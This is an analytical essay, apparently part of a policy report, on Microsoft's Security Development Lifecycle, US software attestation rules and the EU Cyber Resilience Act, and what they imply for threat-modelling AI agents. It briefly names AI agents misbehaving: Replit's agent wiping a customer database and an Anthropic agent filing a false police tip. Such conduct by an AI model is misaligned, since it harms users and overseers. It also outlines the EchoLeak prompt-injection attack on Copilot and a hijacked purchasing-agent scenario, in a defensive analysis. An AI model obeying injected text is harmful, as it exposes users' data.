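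The specialists belonged to the Secure Windows Initiative, which *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) describes as essentially a central consulting team for many products. Michael Howard, one of the specialists, recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that helping teams one at a time worked well but "simply wasn't scalable". He said in Naraine's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (2005) that developers used to write the code and then review it for bugs. Microsoft patched whatever they missed, which made commercial sense because a patch costs almost nothing to copy.

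In 2001, two worms, programs that spread between computers on their own, made that practice look much more damaging. According to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*, Code Red infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks that July. Nimda followed later in the year. Steve Lipner, who managed Microsoft's response, called the period "pretty awful and chaotic" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. Howard recalls that the worms led some customers to rethink their use of Microsoft's web server software, IIS.

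On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft staff a memo that put security ahead of new features. He gave a commercial reason, which was that customers would not be "willing -- or able" to use the company's other work unless they could trust .NET, its new software platform (*Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo*, Redmond Magazine, 2002). This was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry (*Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, 2002) thought it had a better chance than the other two, partly because it came from the top of the company.

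### Two months without new code

The .NET team had already stopped development in late 2001 to train everyone in security and look for bugs. The Windows team had about 9,000 people, several times as many as .NET, and a Microsoft director told SecurityWeek that colleagues at first saw stopping their work as "a ridiculous idea".

In *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner told Stevenson how Microsoft prepared for its Windows staff to work only on security from 1 February 2002. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 staff in a room that held 950. The organisers also built a database so that a named developer would sign off on every file in Windows. The staff began the security work with threat models, which helped them decide which code to review first and which features to switch off or run with fewer rights.

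Cherry's *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (2002) reported that the halt would last a month, but it took two. SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products then had their own halts of one to two months each. Fisher's *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (2002) reported that Microsoft spent more than $100 million on security in six months, mostly because developers had stopped writing code. That is about $12,000 for each of the 8,500 engineers. InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* reported that Gates announced the figure to customers himself. This made it harder to dismiss the halt as a gesture.

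The halt came late in the development of Windows Server 2003, when the product was already functionally complete. Microsoft's best-known results come from that product, so they are evidence for threat modelling before release, but not for doing it at the design stage. Lipner told Stevenson that the threat models for the next version of Windows would be done earlier, when they would be most useful.

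### How the compulsory process worked

Microsoft then turned the emergency work into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle. eWeek dates its formal start to January 2004, and Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that senior leaders authorised it that year. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) sets out the stages.

| Stage | Main security work |
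|---|---|
| Requirements | The product team gets an adviser from the central security team and sets its security goals |
| Design | The team threat models each component and limits what the product exposes by default |
| Implementation | Developers follow coding standards, scan and review the code, and test it with malformed input |
| Verification | During beta testing, the team does another round of code review and security testing |
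| Release | The central security team carries out a Final Security Review |
| Support | The team fixes reported flaws and works out why the earlier stages missed them |

In the threat model, a team listed what each component had to protect, how someone could reach it, what could go wrong and how likely that was. The team then chose countermeasures. Developers took particular care over the code that blocked the worst threats, and testers checked that it worked. Shostack adds that individuals had to sign off on the model as complete and consistent with what the team was building.

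The Final Security Review took place two to six months before the software was finished, which left the team time to make changes. Reviewers from outside the product team questioned the developers, checked bugs that someone had dismissed as harmless and, for major releases, tried to break into the software. Lipner and Howard call the review "not simply a pass/fail exercise", because it gave top management an overall picture of the product's security. The security team therefore seems to have had no veto, and instead advised the executives who could refuse a release. Executives who approved a release did so knowing what the reviewers had found.

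By March 2005, Microsoft was making the lifecycle mandatory for any software that handled personal or sensitive information, would be used by organisations, or would connect to a network. Howard told Naraine that this covered about 90% of Microsoft's products. The exceptions included games for very young children. Almost any AI agent would meet at least one of the criteria. But the final review came before release to customers, so a purely internal test, like those that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic, could have gone ahead without one.

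### Fewer security bulletins

Outside experts wanted proof of Microsoft's progress, and days after the memo, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) offered a guide to judging it. Microsoft measured its progress by the number of security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it fixes flaws. Howard reported these early figures in a 2004 post for Microsoft. Exchange is Microsoft's email server, SQL Server is its database software, and a service pack is a bundle of fixes for an existing product.

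| Product | Period compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on the market | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | 86% |

The Windows row counts only bulletins that Microsoft rated "critical" or "important". Chance can't plausibly explain its fall from 40 to 9. The other counts are small. If bulletins arrived at random and nothing had changed, a split as uneven as SQL Server's would occur about 2% of the time, and one as uneven as Exchange's about 7%.

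Later figures were still good but less dramatic. Naraine reports 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61%, but does not state the period. Lipner and Howard extended the SQL Server comparison to 24 months on either side and still found the results "encouraging", but thought it too early for conclusive claims.

### Other explanations for the fall

One early criticism was that Microsoft had changed its severity ratings between the two versions of Windows. Howard replied in Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that the company had re-rated the older bulletins under the newer rules. This answers the objection, although Microsoft did the re-rating itself.

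One bulletin can also cover several flaws. In July 2002, The Register (2002) described one SQL Server patch that fixed three. Microsoft switched to monthly patches in October 2003, about halfway through Windows Server 2003's first 320 days, and may have combined more fixes in each bulletin after that.

Changed defaults probably explain a good deal. Windows 2000 came with the web server switched on, whereas Windows Server 2003 left it off until someone needed it. *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003* (Howard, 2003) says that Microsoft spent a great deal of time reducing what a default installation exposed. In the two years after release, the new web server needed only one bulletin, for a component that Windows didn't install by default. But the new defaults were partly a result of threat modelling. The teams used their threat models to find features to switch off,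 and the Final Security Review led to further changes in the defaults.

The compiler, the program that turns source code into a working product, is a clearer rival explanation. Microsoft built Windows Server 2003 with a new compiler setting that made many attacks crash the program instead of taking it over. The setting made the flaws behind those attacks less serious, though, as Lipner acknowledged, it did not stop developers from writing them. It could therefore have moved some bulletins out of the top two categories without any threat modelling.

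Researchers may also have paid less attention to the new product. MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the new generation of server systems would take several years to reach even half of those in use, so older versions were the more rewarding target. The Register credits one researcher, David Litchfield, with finding the three SQL Server flaws patched in July 2002. SQL Server had only 13 bulletins in the "before" period, so his moving on to other software could explain part of the fall. But the worms had made Microsoft's security a public issue, so Windows Server 2003 may have had more scrutiny in its first year than Windows 2000 did.

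Microsoft's software very likely became more secure, since three products improved by similar proportions and the defaults alone protected many customers. How much of the improvement came from threat modelling is unknown, because Howard's list of Microsoft's changes also includes training, code scanning, penetration testing and better memory protection, all made within about two years.

Microsoft's specialists also disagreed about the value of threat modelling. Lipner and Howard report a consensus in the central security team that it was the most important part of the lifecycle, partly because it prevents flaws that would otherwise show up in the statistics. David LeBlanc, who wrote *Writing Secure Code* with Howard, replied in Microsoft's *Threat modeling the bold button is boring* that it was the first part he would drop for most Office programs.

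Office's record partly supports LeBlanc. According to Microsoft's *Improvements in Office security*, Word 2007 had two publicly recorded flaws over a period in which the two previous versions had 11 and 12. The Office team was then running enormous numbers of automated tests with malformed files. That approach suits a word processor, because most attacks arrive in a document. It is less suited to finding mistakes about who should have access to what. In Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing*, Howard describes one such mistake, which let anonymous users reach code meant only for administrators. An agent with five tools and several sets of credentials is more like that case than like Word.

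### Testing threat modelling by itself

The best field evidence comes from New York City's cyber defence agency, which had not used threat modelling before. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught it to 25 of the agency's 67 staff, a study they describe in *The Battle for New York* (2018). Each participant had an hour's class and then an hour to apply the method to their own job. They used Center of Gravity, a framework adapted from military planning. The participant identifies the one asset that everything else depends on, what that asset needs to work, what could disrupt those things and who could do it. They then write a defence plan.

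The exercise took 37 minutes on average, and participants proposed 147 defences in total. They estimated that 33% were new, 31% improved on something the agency already had and 36% were already in place. A month later, 20 of the 25 were still using the method in their daily work.

After 120 days, the researchers examined logs and incident reports for the defences that the agency had adopted. These had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three flaws in public web servers. The plans were fairly clearly responsible, because the agency had put the defences in places it wasn't previously watching.

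That is an impressive result for two hours per person, but the study had no comparison group. Staff who spent the same two hours on a penetration test or a list of unprotected servers might have found the same gaps. The participants were volunteers, and two of the agency's own leaders judged the quality of their plans. Many of the 541 blocked attempts might have failed anyway. The study is good evidence that asking what could go wrong is useful, even late, but because the systems were already running, it can't show how much more useful it would have been before launch.

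### Trouble with short release cycles

Microsoft designed the lifecycle for products that took years to build. Many teams now use agile methods and release small changes often, sometimes several times a day. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) states that such teams often neither document their designs nor analyse them for security problems. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) summarises a study in which Bernsmed and colleagues identified 21 challenges to threat modelling with STRIDE in five agile projects.

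STRIDE produces long lists of threats, many of them unimportant. Tuma and colleagues split seven vehicle industry experts into two teams to analyse an app that updates the software in vehicles. One team used STRIDE and ranked the threats afterwards. The other used a variant that starts by identifying the most important assets and looks only for threats to those. The second team found twice as many high-priority threats, while the STRIDE team found more minor ones and finished early. With only one team per method, the difference could easily be due to the people. But starting with the assets is a sensible shortcut for a team with little time, and for an agent it would mean starting with the credentials whose misuse could do the most damage.

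Keeping threat models up to date is another difficulty. For *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*, Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021) interviewed 11 security experts who work on systems such as vehicles and industrial equipment. Organisations often left a threat model unchanged after modifying the system, and relied mainly on colleagues and checklists to judge the model's quality.

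Making threat modelling compulsory did not solve these problems at Microsoft. In 2008, Shostack, who then ran the company's threat modelling, estimated that most people doing it had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. The official method had nine steps, some of which only an expert could do, and many engineers could not make sense of the advice to "think like an attacker".

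The rule required threat models of "all new features and the product as a whole". As a side effect, each small crew modelled its own feature, and teams built the overall model from those pieces. The IBM interviews point to a similar gap between teams, so a rule for agents would do better to start with the whole system.

Following Shostack's remedies, Microsoft simplified the method to four steps, and teams recorded threats as bugs and countermeasures as features, which developers already knew how to schedule. The company changed its approach to threat modelling as it moved to agile methods and cloud services, and by 2024 it was promoting a "continuous" version of the lifecycle (Microsoft, 2024).

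### How far other companies followed

Microsoft published the lifecycle in 2008 and gave away some of its tools. Shostack reports in *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling* that Google, Amazon and the US government have adopted the four questions, and that researchers published more papers on threat modelling in 2023 than in the years 2003 to 2016 combined.

But adopting four questions is much easier than halting a release over the answers. In 2017, fifteen years after the Gates memo, New York's cyber defence agency was still not using threat modelling, and Stevens and colleagues considered this typical of large organisations. Among the practitioners Hermann and colleagues interviewed, even those who used threat modelling mostly did so informally. Many companies seem to have copied the method, but far fewer made the review compulsory. Federal rules later gave some suppliers a reason to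 adopt more of the process.

### What Microsoft's process missed in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and files. In January 2025, the research firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could use prompt injection to steal that data by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June under the name EchoLeak. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*, Microsoft said no attacker had used the flaw to get customers' data.

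Microsoft had added material on AI to the lifecycle by January 2022, and Copilot had a filter for detecting injected instructions and another control on links. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack got past both controls. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those products all combine access to private data, exposure to an outsider's text and a way to send data out.

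Microsoft evidently had an answer to Shostack's question "What can go wrong?", but it was weaker at dealing with the problem and checking the result. It relied on filters to recognise an attack, when removing any one of the three ingredients would have prevented the theft. Removing the first two would have made Copilot far less useful, since people buy it to search their emails and files together. Blocking the ways to send data out would have reduced its usefulness much less. The public accounts don't show whether Microsoft's threat model left out this route or whether the team knew about it and trusted the filters.

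Copilot's default configuration was vulnerable, even though safe defaults were among the lifecycle's founding principles and had probably made Windows Server 2003 much more secure. Still, one flaw doesn't show that the process is useless. Lipner and Howard never promised software without vulnerabilities, and nobody knows how many the process prevented in Copilot.

A year later, in June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) described SearchLeak, which also combined prompt injection with other flaws but required the victim to click a link. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the UK cyber security centre's warning about prompt injection.

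### The lifecycle for AI

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an expansion of the lifecycle for AI. It acknowledged that traditional threat models do not account for prompt injection, poisoned data or malicious use of tools, and that new tools and changes in agents' behaviour outpace traditional reviews. The expansion covers six areas:

- threat modelling specific to AI;
- better visibility of what AI systems are doing;
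- protection for the data they keep in memory;
- separate identities and limited permissions for agents;
- a process for releasing models;
- ways to shut a system down safely.

Most of these match weaknesses in the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Limited permissions would have protected Lemkin's database at Replit, and better visibility would have helped Anthropic find its agent's false police tip sooner. But the announcement was an outline, with detailed guidance to follow, and included no results. It also did not specify what a product team must now do before a release or who can stop the release.

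Microsoft wants the new lifecycle to be "a way of working, not a checklist", with requirements that teams can adapt. This makes sense for systems that behave differently from one run to the next, and it should discourage people from just ticking boxes. But a reviewer who wants to hold back a product needs a definite requirement to cite. Microsoft could keep most of the guidance flexible and still set a few firm rules, such as that no agent gets live credentials before someone has reviewed what it could do with them.

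In an April notice to customers, Microsoft (2026) said it plans to build advanced AI models into the lifecycle to find vulnerabilities. These could ease the shortage of experts and make it practical to repeat a review after every change. But someone must still be responsible for deciding how much access an agent should have, which is a different job from finding flaws in code.

### Why Microsoft changed, and who has the same reasons

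Microsoft had STRIDE for more than two years, and its consulting team for about two, before Gates made security a priority for everyone. Knowledge alone was therefore not enough to change the company. Public harm, pressure from customers, an executive with the authority to stop work, and a single owner for the process also seem to have mattered. These four conditions arose within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say which were essential.

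Executive authority is the part of Microsoft's approach that organisations deploying agents can most easily reproduce. Lipner and Howard write that the 2002 halts would have been much harder without active support from top management. The .NET team had stopped work before the Gates memo, so the leaders of a single product can also order a halt, but they can't make the rest of the company follow. Any chief executive can order a review of agents before the agents get access to live systems. TrendAI's survey suggests that some organisations instead use that authority to override serious security concerns.

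Ownership is harder to assign for AI agents than it was for Windows. Microsoft wrote Windows, set the release date and employed the reviewers. A company that deploys an agent may buy the model from one supplier and the tools from several others, and the Splunk survey suggests that many companies have no clear owner even for monitoring AI. But the deploying company usually decides which credentials the agent gets, so it can make one team responsible for that decision without controlling the model.

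The public harm from agents has so far been smaller and more scattered than the harm from Code Red. That worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers, and their owners all knew whose software was to blame. Replit's agent hurt one customer, and some victims of the AI companies' tests didn't notice until someone told them. Publicity has still had some effect at Replit and the AI companies.

Customer pressure is the condition that deployers most often lack. Microsoft could see that it might lose business, and it was rich and established enough to survive a two-month delay. Many companies selling agents probably could not survive one. A company that builds an agent for its own staff has no outside customers to lose, and most of the customers in Hermann and colleagues' interviews asked for little security. A buyer that wants agents threat modelled before launch will probably have to make it a condition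 of the sale.

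## Government purchasing and market rules, 2021 to 2026

The US federal government is one of the few customers large enough to pressure the whole software industry. In 2021, it began making secure development a condition of buying software. It dropped that condition in January 2026, apparently without having measured its effects.

The attempt followed a break-in at SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in Orion's updates. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then spied on nine federal agencies, among others. The agencies had only installed an update from a trusted supplier. Its safety depended on how SolarWinds built its software, which the agencies couldn't see.

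Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish guidance on secure software development and the White House budget office (OMB) to make agencies follow it.

### How threat modelling dropped out

NIST's main guidance was the Secure Software Development Framework, a catalogue of recommended practices. Version 1.1, published in February 2022, recommends assessing a product's risks with methods such as threat modelling. It also recommends a design review by someone who did not work on the design, or by an automated process, and suggests making one leader or team accountable for releases. NIST drew partly on Microsoft's lifecycle, which it cites beside many of the tasks.

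Threat modelling looked likely to become part of federal purchasing. NIST had already ranked it first among six recommended types of technique for checking software, and Dark Reading's *NIST Brings Threat Modeling into the Spotlight* predicted that suppliers would soon face questions about it.

The budget office's director, Shalanda Young, set out the purchasing rule in memorandum M-22-18. Young (2022), in *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, told agencies to use only software whose producers had provided an attestation, a signed statement that they follow stated security practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the standard form. According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the supplier promised to:

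1. build its software in secure environments, with measures such as monitoring, encrypted credentials and multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password);
2. make a good-faith effort to keep its own code and outside components trustworthy;
3. record where its code and components came from, as far as feasible;
4. check for vulnerabilities before each release, have a process for dealing with them and accept reports from outsiders.

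None of these promises mentions threat modelling, perhaps for a clerical reason. NIST matched each task in its framework to parts of the executive order, and CISA built the form around four of those parts. NIST had matched threat modelling to a different part, the general one about attesting to secure practices, so the form left it out. The form's appendix lists the independent design review, but only as a reference beside the promise to check for vulnerabilities with "automated tools or comparable processes".

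A supplier that scanned its code for known flaws could therefore sign truthfully without asking how someone might misuse the design. For example, a code scan would probably have missed SaaStr's shared database.

### Who checked

In most cases, an agency could use the software once the supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had signed the form "to the best of my knowledge". Nobody had to check that the claims were true. CISA estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, including gathering the information. Suppliers could submit an assessment by an approved outside firm instead of signing, and agencies could require one for critical products. Some insurers now use similar certification for AI agents.

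The main deterrent was legal, since wilfully giving false information on the form could be a crime. Federal News Network reported that the Justice Department was also stepping up its use of the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that deceive it. But CISA had softened the form during drafting by adding the "good-faith" wording, and it is hard to prove that a company lied about making a good-faith effort. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* notes that CISA also let a designee sign in place of a top executive.

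In January 2025, President Biden ordered CISA to check a sample of the attestations against supporting evidence (Executive Order 14144). President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306.

Suppliers that could not sign could still make the sale, but they had to list the practices they couldn't attest to, explain how they were limiting the risk and submit a plan for catching up. *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) added that an agency satisfied with these documents could keep using the software but had to ask the budget office for an extension. If the agency was not satisfied, or did not ask, it had to stop using the software. This was a serious penalty, but it also hurt the agency, which might depend on the product every day, so agencies had a reason to accept a weak plan.

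### A slow and uneven start

The first deadline, for critical software, was 11 June 2023, but two days before then Young postponed it until three months after the form's approval. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) gives the new date as 8 June 2024 and warns that the matching change to federal purchasing regulations would not be ready by then. The deadline for other software was three months later. The rule was therefore in force for less than 20 months before its repeal.

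Agencies also handled the attestation forms differently. NASA SEWP, a purchasing office that serves many agencies, said agencies had to put the forms in CISA's central repository. The Department of Transportation told suppliers not to submit forms to the repository. The two instructions are compatible if Transportation uploaded the forms itself, but suppliers still had to learn each agency's procedure.

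The Pentagon had similar trouble. According to MeriTalk, a Pentagon report based on more than 400 responses to questions about software security found that vendors were unsure what evidence made an attestation valid or how often they had to provide it. They broadly agreed on what secure development involves, so their confusion was mostly about how to prove they were doing it.

Some software producers had little reason to cooperate and may have preferred to lose the sale. Inside Privacy's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Self-Attestations by Software Developers* points out that many sell through resellers or supply parts for other companies' products, and that these sales may bring in only a small share of their revenue.

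### What attestation changed

There is almost no evidence of what attestation changed. Young's 2023 memorandum committed the budget office to counting the products that fell short and the extensions and waivers in place at each agency, but no results seem to be public. DEVOPSdigest's *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form*, an opinion article by a vendor, implies that few suppliers responded but gives no number.

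A count of forms would not show whether software became more secure. A commentary in Federal News Network argued that the budget office should not let CISA judge the rule by the number of PDFs it received, and proposed tracking what agencies ask for in their requests for proposals. That would be better, but it would still measure demand rather than security. Microsoft's bulletin counts were imperfect, but they measured flaws in products before and after the change.

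The rule may still have had some effect, because a chief executive who has to sign a statement about the company's build systems will probably ask someone whether it is true. Some companies may have fixed problems before signing. The Securities and Exchange Commission's lawsuit against SolarWinds and its security chief over statements to investors gave executives another reason to pay attention. One commentator told Federal News Network that the suit had made "everybody perk up in the C-suite". The commission dropped the case in November 2025.

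### The repeal

Young's successor, Russell Vought, rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) argued that the rules were "unproven and burdensome" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Vought also argued that the rules distracted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and ignored insecure hardware.

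The word "unproven" is fair, and the complaint about compliance is reasonable because suppliers filling in a form about themselves can do well through careful wording as well as careful engineering. The form resembles the cheap checklist in the four-week review example, which beat a proper review because the insurer couldn't tell the two apart. But Vought offered no evidence that the replacement works better, and CISA had never had the chance to check a sample of the forms.

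Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and have policies that match their own assessment of risk. They may keep using the form, and may contractually require suppliers to provide a list of their software's components. Cybersecurity Dive reports that agencies now decide how much to ask of suppliers. A capable agency could ask for more than the old form did, including a threat model dated before launch, but Vought set no common minimum for suppliers, so a busy agency could ask for very little.

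The best argument for a uniform rule is that it gives agencies bargaining power. In the earlier example, a supplier that did the four-week review ended up 20,000 worse off than one that skipped it. Suppose that supplier earns a profit of 5,000 from each of ten agencies. If only one agency insists on a review, the supplier will give up that sale. It will do the review if all ten insist, because refusing would lose it 50,000. It can then show the same review to every agency instead of answering ten different questionnaires.

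A uniform rule also protects agencies with few security specialists, which may ask for little on their own. But it only helps if it requires something useful. For AI agents, a short rule that required a threat model and let each agency decide how closely to examine it would probably have been more useful than the 2024 form.

### Europe makes risk assessment a condition of sale

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It applies whoever the buyer is, so a supplier can't avoid it by giving up government customers.

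Article 13 requires the manufacturer to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and to use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. The assessment must consider the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use, including the environment it will run in and the assets it needs to protect. The manufacturer must document the assessment, include it in the technical file before sale and update it as appropriate while it supports the product.

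The Act lets manufacturers choose their method, so it does not require STRIDE or a diagram. But a manufacturer that does the assessment properly will have to answer questions very similar to Shostack's second and third. Prompt injection is clearly foreseeable for an agent that reads email, so an assessment that left it out would be hard to defend.

Most manufacturers will check their own compliance, as American suppliers did, although some important and critical products need an outside assessment. Unlike under the American rules, authorities can demand the technical file and order a company to correct or withdraw a product. A breach of the main duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

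The risk of a fine could easily outweigh the cost of a review. If the amounts in the four-week example were in euros, a 1-in-750 chance of a €15 million fine would cost the company an expected €20,000, enough to cancel the advantage of shipping without a review. Actual fines will probably be far below the maximum, and it is unknown how strictly national authorities will enforce the Act.

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, but its duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents starts on 11 September 2026. The technical standards that explain how to comply are running late. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports that in July the European Commission proposed giving the drafters two more months, without changing the dates in the Act. DIGITALEUROPE, a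 technology industry association, had asked for more in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), which calls for tying the Act's dates to the availability of the standards. Manufacturers can fairly complain if the standards arrive too late to use, but they can start assessing risks without them.

In 2026 the EU agreed a longer delay under a separate law, the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The amendment also aligned the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

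Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers an agent depends mostly on how the customer gets it:

- An agent sold as software to install on a computer is a product, so the Act covers it.
- If an installed agent relies on the manufacturer's own servers for one of its functions, the Act covers that remote processing too.
- An agent that customers use purely as an online service is generally outside the Act, although other EU security law may apply to the provider.
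- An agent that a company builds for its own staff is also outside, because the company never puts it on the market.

The law would probably cover a coding agent with a desktop app but not one that runs entirely in a web browser. This distinction makes sense for a law about products, but it has little to do with how dangerous an agent is, because a browser-based agent with a database password can delete the same records as an installed one.

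### What buyers can ask of agents now

The clearest official request for threat modelling is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, voluntary guidance issued in May 2026 by ASD's ACSC and partner agencies, including CISA. It recommends realistic threat modelling when an organisation plans to deploy an agent, using current lists of threats such as OWASP's. An appendix lists threat modelling among the prerequisites for implementing agents. The guidance is for organisations that run agents as well as for vendors, so it reaches people whom purchasing rules don't cover.

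One scenario in the guidance shows why suppliers' promises are not enough. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The tool's supplier might have kept all four promises on the US form, since the damage depended on the access the organisation gave the agent.

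Governments have promoted the guidance since then, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review it. That may help teams that don't know the threats, but it will do less for teams that know them and deploy agents anyway.

NIST's work on agents is also voluntary, and much of it is at an early stage. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes a programme, launched in February, to develop standards for how agents are secured, identified and made to work together. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned listening sessions from April, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the work may later influence purchasing requirements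 and companies' checks on vendors. That is plausible, because the attestation form grew out of a NIST framework, but the form also shows that a recommendation can be left out before it becomes a contract requirement.

NIST has also published a version of its *Secure Software Development Framework* for generative AI. This version describes its additions as specific to AI model development, so it is more useful to a company that trains a model than to one that connects a finished model to its payroll system.

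Federal contract clauses could go further, because a supplier that accepts one has to comply. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted one in early 2026. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have put the clause in all contracts for AI capabilities. In June, GSA narrowed the clause to contracts in which a language model processes government data. PilieroMazza, a law firm, considers the duties for those contractors far more detailed and enforceable than before.

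The revised clause would apply to developers, operators, integrators and service providers along the supply chain, as well as to the company that signs the contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). This addresses a weakness of the attestation rule, which exempted the makers of components. But PSC (2026), a trade association for federal contractors, calls the duty unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer may have no contract with the supplier and may not know that the government is using its model.

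The clause was still a proposal when comments closed on 3 August. According to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026), GSA could adopt it through formal rulemaking, a quicker deviation from its existing rules, or both. The clause covers the protection of government data, so it would probably not require a threat model as such.

Private buyers often send suppliers a security questionnaire before signing a contract, and can choose whether to ask about threat modelling. The suppliers' answers matter most if the contract makes them binding. Most ordinary questions, such as those about encryption or staff training, would reveal little about what an agent could do with its tools. Buyers would learn more by asking to see the agent's threat model, its date and the design changes that followed from it. A supplier would find it harder to fake a document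 that has to match the product than to invent an answer to a yes-or-no question.

| Measure | Status | Threat model before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| US attestation form | Required for covered software from 2024 to January 2026, now optional | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding, with most duties from December 2027 | Requires a risk assessment before sale, by any suitable method |
| May 2026 guidance on agents | Voluntary | Recommended |
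| NIST's development framework | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Recommended |
| NIST's agent standards | Voluntary and in development | No requirement |
| GSA's AI clause | Proposed, and binding only if GSA adopts it and puts it in a contract | Probably not |
| Private questionnaires | Binding if the contract includes the answers | Depends on the buyer |

### Agents that nobody sells

Even a strict purchasing rule would miss many agents, because organisations often assemble their own from parts. If, while the attestation rule was in force, a federal agency had built the five-tool agent that Leath and Huang scanned, it might have bought access to the model and the database, downloaded a free web browser and an open-source program for running agents, and written the instructions itself.

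The suppliers of the model and the database would have had to sign the form. The browser and the open-source program would have been exempt. The finished agent would also have been exempt, because the rule did not cover software that an agency developed itself. Young expected agencies to follow secure practices in their own development, but did not require them to attest to it. Even if every supplier had been honest and competent, the agent could still have sent the database to a stranger, because the danger came from the combination of tools and credentials that the agency chose.

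Hiring a contractor did not necessarily close the gap. Under the 2023 memorandum, software built by a contractor could count as the agency's own if the agency could ensure secure practices from requirements through maintenance. The agency's chief information officer decided doubtful cases. If a contractor only configured a product that already needed an attestation, the product's maker still had to sign the attestation form, but the form did not cover the access the contractor gave the product.

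Vought's memorandum is slightly better on this point because it makes the head of each agency responsible for all software on the agency's network, whoever wrote it. Federal agencies also already need an official to authorise an information system before it operates. An agency could require that official to see a threat model before any agent, purchased or built in-house, gets live credentials, and again whenever the agent gains a new tool.

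Most private companies have no outside authority that approves their internal systems. When a company builds an agent for its own staff, there is also no customer who can refuse to buy it. But the company may want insurance against the losses the agent could cause, and an insurer can ask about the finished system regardless of who built it.

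## Cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, 2020 to 2023

Cyber insurance covers some of the costs of attacks on a company's computers and data. For years, insurers sold it without asking much about security. Ransomware made that expensive, and between 2020 and 2023 most insurers began refusing to cover companies without multi-factor authentication. This is the clearest case of insurers changing how companies protect themselves, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) draws on it for lessons about insuring AI agents.

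### Short questionnaires and cheap cover

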